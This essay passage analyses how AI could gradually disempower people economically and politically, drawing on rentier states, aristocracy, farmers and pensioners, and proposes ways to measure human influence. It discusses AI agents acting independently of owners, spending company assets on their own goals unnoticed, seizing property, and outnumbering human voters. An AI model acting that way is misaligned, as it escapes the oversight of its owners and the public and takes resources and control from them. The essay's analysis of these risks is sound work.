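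Kulveit and colleagues call an outcome like the one in the table "relative disempowerment". People may be richer than ever, living on investments or government payments, while AI systems direct a growing share of resources. Politicians might still win elections but rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Human creators might survive in niche markets or as directors of AI-driven projects. Some would make work mainly for AI audiences, much as many creators now cater to recommendation algorithms.

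Even if the human-run sector grows, people could still face absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. If AI systems' demand for land and energy tripled the price of necessities, a sector with 81% more income could buy 40% less of them. Kulveit and colleagues add that suppliers might stop making some goods for people once people's spending became too small to matter. In politics, absolute disempowerment means a state that treats human involvement as a security risk and has laws nobody can follow without a machine.

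Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison illustrates how a culture can flourish without much influence. But these peoples lost their land to conquest and broken treaties rather than to cheaper competitors, and some later regained influence through the law. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half of the harvestable salmon in their traditional fishing grounds. The tribes' economic power had little to do with the ruling, but they had waited over a century for a government willing to enforce the treaties.

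*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a similar split in the economy. In one of its scenarios, AI systems keep and invest what they earn, while people continue working with the machines they own. The human economy keeps running as its share falls towards zero, and inequality among people may even decline after an initial rise. This arrangement lasts only as long as the AI systems respect human property, and the two economies might come into conflict over scarce resources. Inequality within a country is the same whether AI's earnings go to the AI or to foreigners. The citizens of a country that rents all its AI from abroad could therefore become marginal even if people elsewhere owned everything.

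A surviving producer may also depend on AI-run firms. Suppose the potter with $60,000 in yearly sales gets 80% of her orders through an AI-run marketplace. If the marketplace raises its fee from 10% to 25%, she loses $7,200 a year. An AI-run bank could refuse to renew her loan unless she let its software set her prices. She would still make and sell pots, so she would still be counted as a survivor. Human musicians on Deezer similarly depend on its policy of not recommending AI-generated tracks, and Deezer could drop that policy at any time.

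### States that do not need their citizens' taxes

Kulveit and colleagues draw their main historical evidence for the influence premise from rentier states, whose governments rely more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on taxes. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and the government can use its income to keep elites and the army loyal.

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI systems' use of tokens, applies the parallel to AI. It argues that governments should pass such a tax now, before they stop depending on workers and lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax would itself give governments an income that doesn't come from workers. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty with redistribution in general, because people who live on government payments lose their economic leverage over the state and become dependent on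 it.

The evidence from oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been authoritarian for other reasons. They followed countries over much longer periods, including the years before those countries relied on oil or minerals, and found that growing reliance on these resources did not make countries more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over the profits that foreign companies had collected.

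If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the income. A government that owned the AI-run firms would resemble a modern oil state. If private owners kept the profits, the government would instead depend on those owners, who could turn their market power into political power. Institutions matter too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxes its workers heavily, so we can't infer from its example what would happen if the state no longer needed them.

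The Gulf monarchies complicate the argument further. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have little say over their governments but are generally well off, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Foreigners make up almost 90% of the population and do most of the work, but have even less influence than citizens. Being needed is therefore not enough to give people influence, at least when the state can replace individual workers and send them home.

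In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but doubts that taxation is the crucial link, since many Americans pay no federal income tax and can still vote. He thinks people's leverage comes from what they could do if a government went too far, such as striking, rebelling or not being there to do the work. AI would weaken all these threats, so on his account a government that still taxed its citizens could ignore them once machines did the work and the policing.

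### Owning the AI-run economy

People might keep their influence by owning the firms that AI systems run. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this would not work for long in a competitive AI economy, even if people began with all the capital and nobody used force. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

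Millidge gives several reasons why today's owners of capital may not capture all the wealth AI creates. Factories and railways replaced land as the most profitable kind of capital, and AI may similarly create new kinds that today's owners don't hold. Spreading money across the whole economy is hard, because index funds mostly track established companies while much of the growth comes from new ones. Investors also can't predict exactly how much a venture will earn, so they can't set terms that capture all of its value. Independent AI agents could keep and reinvest the rest.

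According to Millidge, even a 1% leak to newcomers in each round of growth would eventually dilute the original owners' share, and he thinks the real leak is above 50%. The size of the leak makes an enormous difference. If capital grows at a rate g, and newcomers keep a fraction ℓ of the gains on the original owners' capital, the owners' share after t years is

[(1 + g(1 − ℓ)) / (1 + g)]ᵗ

With growth of 20% a year, the original owners still hold 95% of all capital after thirty years if the leak is 1%, and 60% if it is 10%. If the leak is 50%, they hold 7% but are 17 times as rich as when they started. Millidge likewise expects that people could live far better than today while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

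Some readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this overlooks the families who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. A stronger reply is that Millidge's aristocrats faced industrialists who wanted to get rich themselves, whereas AI systems that faithfully served their owners would work only to enrich those owners. There might then be almost no leak. But these owners could still lose ground to AI systems that nobody owns, if those grow faster.

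Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an essay that reaches the opposite conclusion from Millidge's. If AI does all the work and everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so each person's share of wealth stays fixed forever. People as a group would keep control of capital, but anyone who started with none would have no way to earn any.

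That would be little comfort to most people. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.75 for American wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything. They favour universal basic capital, which would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital. People must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights, or ownership would become concentrated again. Alaska's oil fund is similar, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Residents can't sell their future dividends, but they don't control them either, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half.

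Ownership also has to survive even if AI systems become powerful enough to ignore it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that people could live entirely on income from property even if AI systems had no use for human labour. He argues that AI systems would own property too and would hesitate to seize people's, because that might damage capital markets in general. This is plausible, but governments have sometimes taken one group's property without ruining everyone else's. Henry VIII seized the land of England's monasteries in the 1530s and sold much of it, and the buyers evidently trusted that they could keep it.

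Even secure owners may have little say in what their firms do. Millidge points out that managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and that this gap would be wider with AI managers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that the best returns may come from pooling as much capital as possible and letting a few people or AI systems decide how to use it. Savers who joined such a pool would give up their influence, though they would still receive income.

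*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run companies with human owners, notes that owners would not willingly let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. Their unwillingness helps only if they notice the spending. For other kinds of disempowerment, the paper recommends political remedies. Mowshowitz expects many people to set up AI systems that act independently from the start, because systems that must wait for an owner's instructions would lose to ones that don't.

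### Farmers and pensioners

Millidge concedes that people's political power would probably outlast their economic power, and that growing welfare states might pass on much of AI's gains. Some groups in democracies already have far more influence than their share of economic output would suggest. Farming produces a little over 1% of the European Union's GDP, but farm policy takes up almost a third of its 2021–27 budget. After farmers blocked roads with tractors in early 2024, the European Commission withdrew a proposal to halve pesticide use.

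Farmers often have less influence where they are more important to the economy. In *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981), the political scientist Robert Bates described governments that held down the prices paid to farmers, who were most of the population, to keep food cheap in the cities. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups can organise more easily than large ones. Suppose 2 million farmers in a country of 100 million receive $10 billion in subsidies. Each farmer gains $5,000 and has good reason to join a protest, while everyone else loses about $100 and may never notice.

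Land and voting rules also help farmers keep political influence. Farms can't move abroad, and they are spread over many electoral districts. In the United States, Wyoming elects as many senators as California, though it has about 600,000 people and California has almost 40 million. Many voters also sympathise with farmers or worry about relying on imported food.

Human-run producers could share some of these advantages. If they made up 1% of the economy, doubling their income would cost everyone else only about 1% of theirs. But Olson's argument could also work against them. A law requiring human review of claims would cost an AI-run firm with ten million claims about $10 million a year, giving the firm good reason to lobby against it. The benefits would be spread over policyholders, most of whom rarely make a claim. If machines can do their work, human reviewers also have no means of disruption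 comparable to farmers blocking a motorway with tractors.

The number of farms in the EU fell by more than a third between 2005 and 2020, even though farm policy remained a large part of the EU budget. A group can therefore keep its political influence while many of its producers disappear. However, farmers' influence is narrow, since it gets them money and exemptions but little control over anything else.

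Pensioners may be a better comparison for people in an AI-run economy, because most pensioners no longer work and live partly on money the state collects from others. Politicians still court them because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire and whose work the state needs. AI systems won't become human pensioners, so people would not have the same alliance with them.

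Votes also protect people only while they are most of the electorate. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots gain legal personhood and join the workforce. They become the main producers and consumers, and then most of the electorate, leaving people with little power even if they all vote together. This would require a change in the law, so people would have to give up their majority while they still had it, perhaps because they thought AI systems deserved a vote.

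People could also vote to reserve jobs such as judge and priest for humans. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham discusses a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which reserving enough of these jobs keeps wages growing even when machines could do everything, but society gives up a growing fraction of its potential output. Nottingham adds that high wages would encourage employers to automate the work, as happened with the handloom weavers. Pressure on the law would therefore grow as it raised wages.

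### What a small niche can preserve

A niche that gives people no influence today could still help them regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to restore it. They do not think delegation alone meets this definition, because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

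Restoration is more realistic when people still have the necessary skills. In the 2000s, American nuclear weapons engineers needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which the government had last made in the 1980s. The government had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left, so relearning it took years and tens of millions of dollars. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its courses but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Bringing it back was easy because some people still knew how to navigate by the stars.

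Even a very small niche can make a large difference to whether people can regain work they have lost to AI. Suppose each trained claims reviewer can train one newcomer every two years, so the number of reviewers doubles in that time. If human reviewers now handle 2% of claims, they could handle all of them again in about 11 years. If they handle 0.1%, it would take about 20 years. Cutting the niche to a twentieth of its size adds less than nine years, but if nobody can judge a claim any more, nobody can train new reviewers.

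A niche can also preserve independent judgement. If human reviewers refused 8% of a random sample of claims and machines refused 12% of the same sample, a regulator would have reason to investigate. Comparing refusal rates on the two firms' ordinary claims would be less useful, because insurers that pay for human review may have different customers. The regulator would also learn little from the shared sample if the human reviewers relied on a summary by the same AI system, since they might repeat its mistakes.

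None of this guarantees that people could reverse course. They would also need the authority to reclaim decisions and enough electricity, data and money to carry them out. A thousand skilled reviewers can't restore human control if the AI-run firms hold all the files and no court will order the firms to hand them over.

### Measuring influence separately from survival

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how effectively democratic procedures still influence outcomes. The table applies similar measures to two imaginary countries. In the first, the reviewing firm has kept its niche, but nobody can change how machines settle the other claims. In the second, every human-run claims firm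 has closed, but parliament sets the rules and anyone can appeal to a human judge.

| Measure | Country with a niche | Country with rules and appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run share of output | 2% | 0% |
| Share of claims that people decide | 2% | 0.1%, all on appeal |
| New laws on claims that change what the machines do | 1 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| Who can refuse a machine's decision | Customers of insurers that use the reviewing firm | Everyone |
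| Time until people could decide all claims again | 11 years | 20 years |

People in the second country have far more influence now, even though it has no human-run producers left. The first country could restore human decision-making sooner, if anyone there had the power to order it. Ranking the two countries only by the human-run share of output would put them in the wrong order for people's present influence.

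Counting decisions gives a $50 claim for a broken window the same weight as a ruling that affects a million policyholders, so weighting them by the money or the number of people involved would be better. Employers also tend to overstate how much their staff decide, so an auditor might have to test reviewers with planted errors, as an insurer could.

The ability to refuse or restore is the hardest to measure, because a right that nobody uses may no longer work. A government could test it by switching off the AI systems in one region for a week and counting how many claims people settle. England's government passed a similar test by accident in 2020. It could restore the teachers' grades within days only because the teachers had already submitted them.
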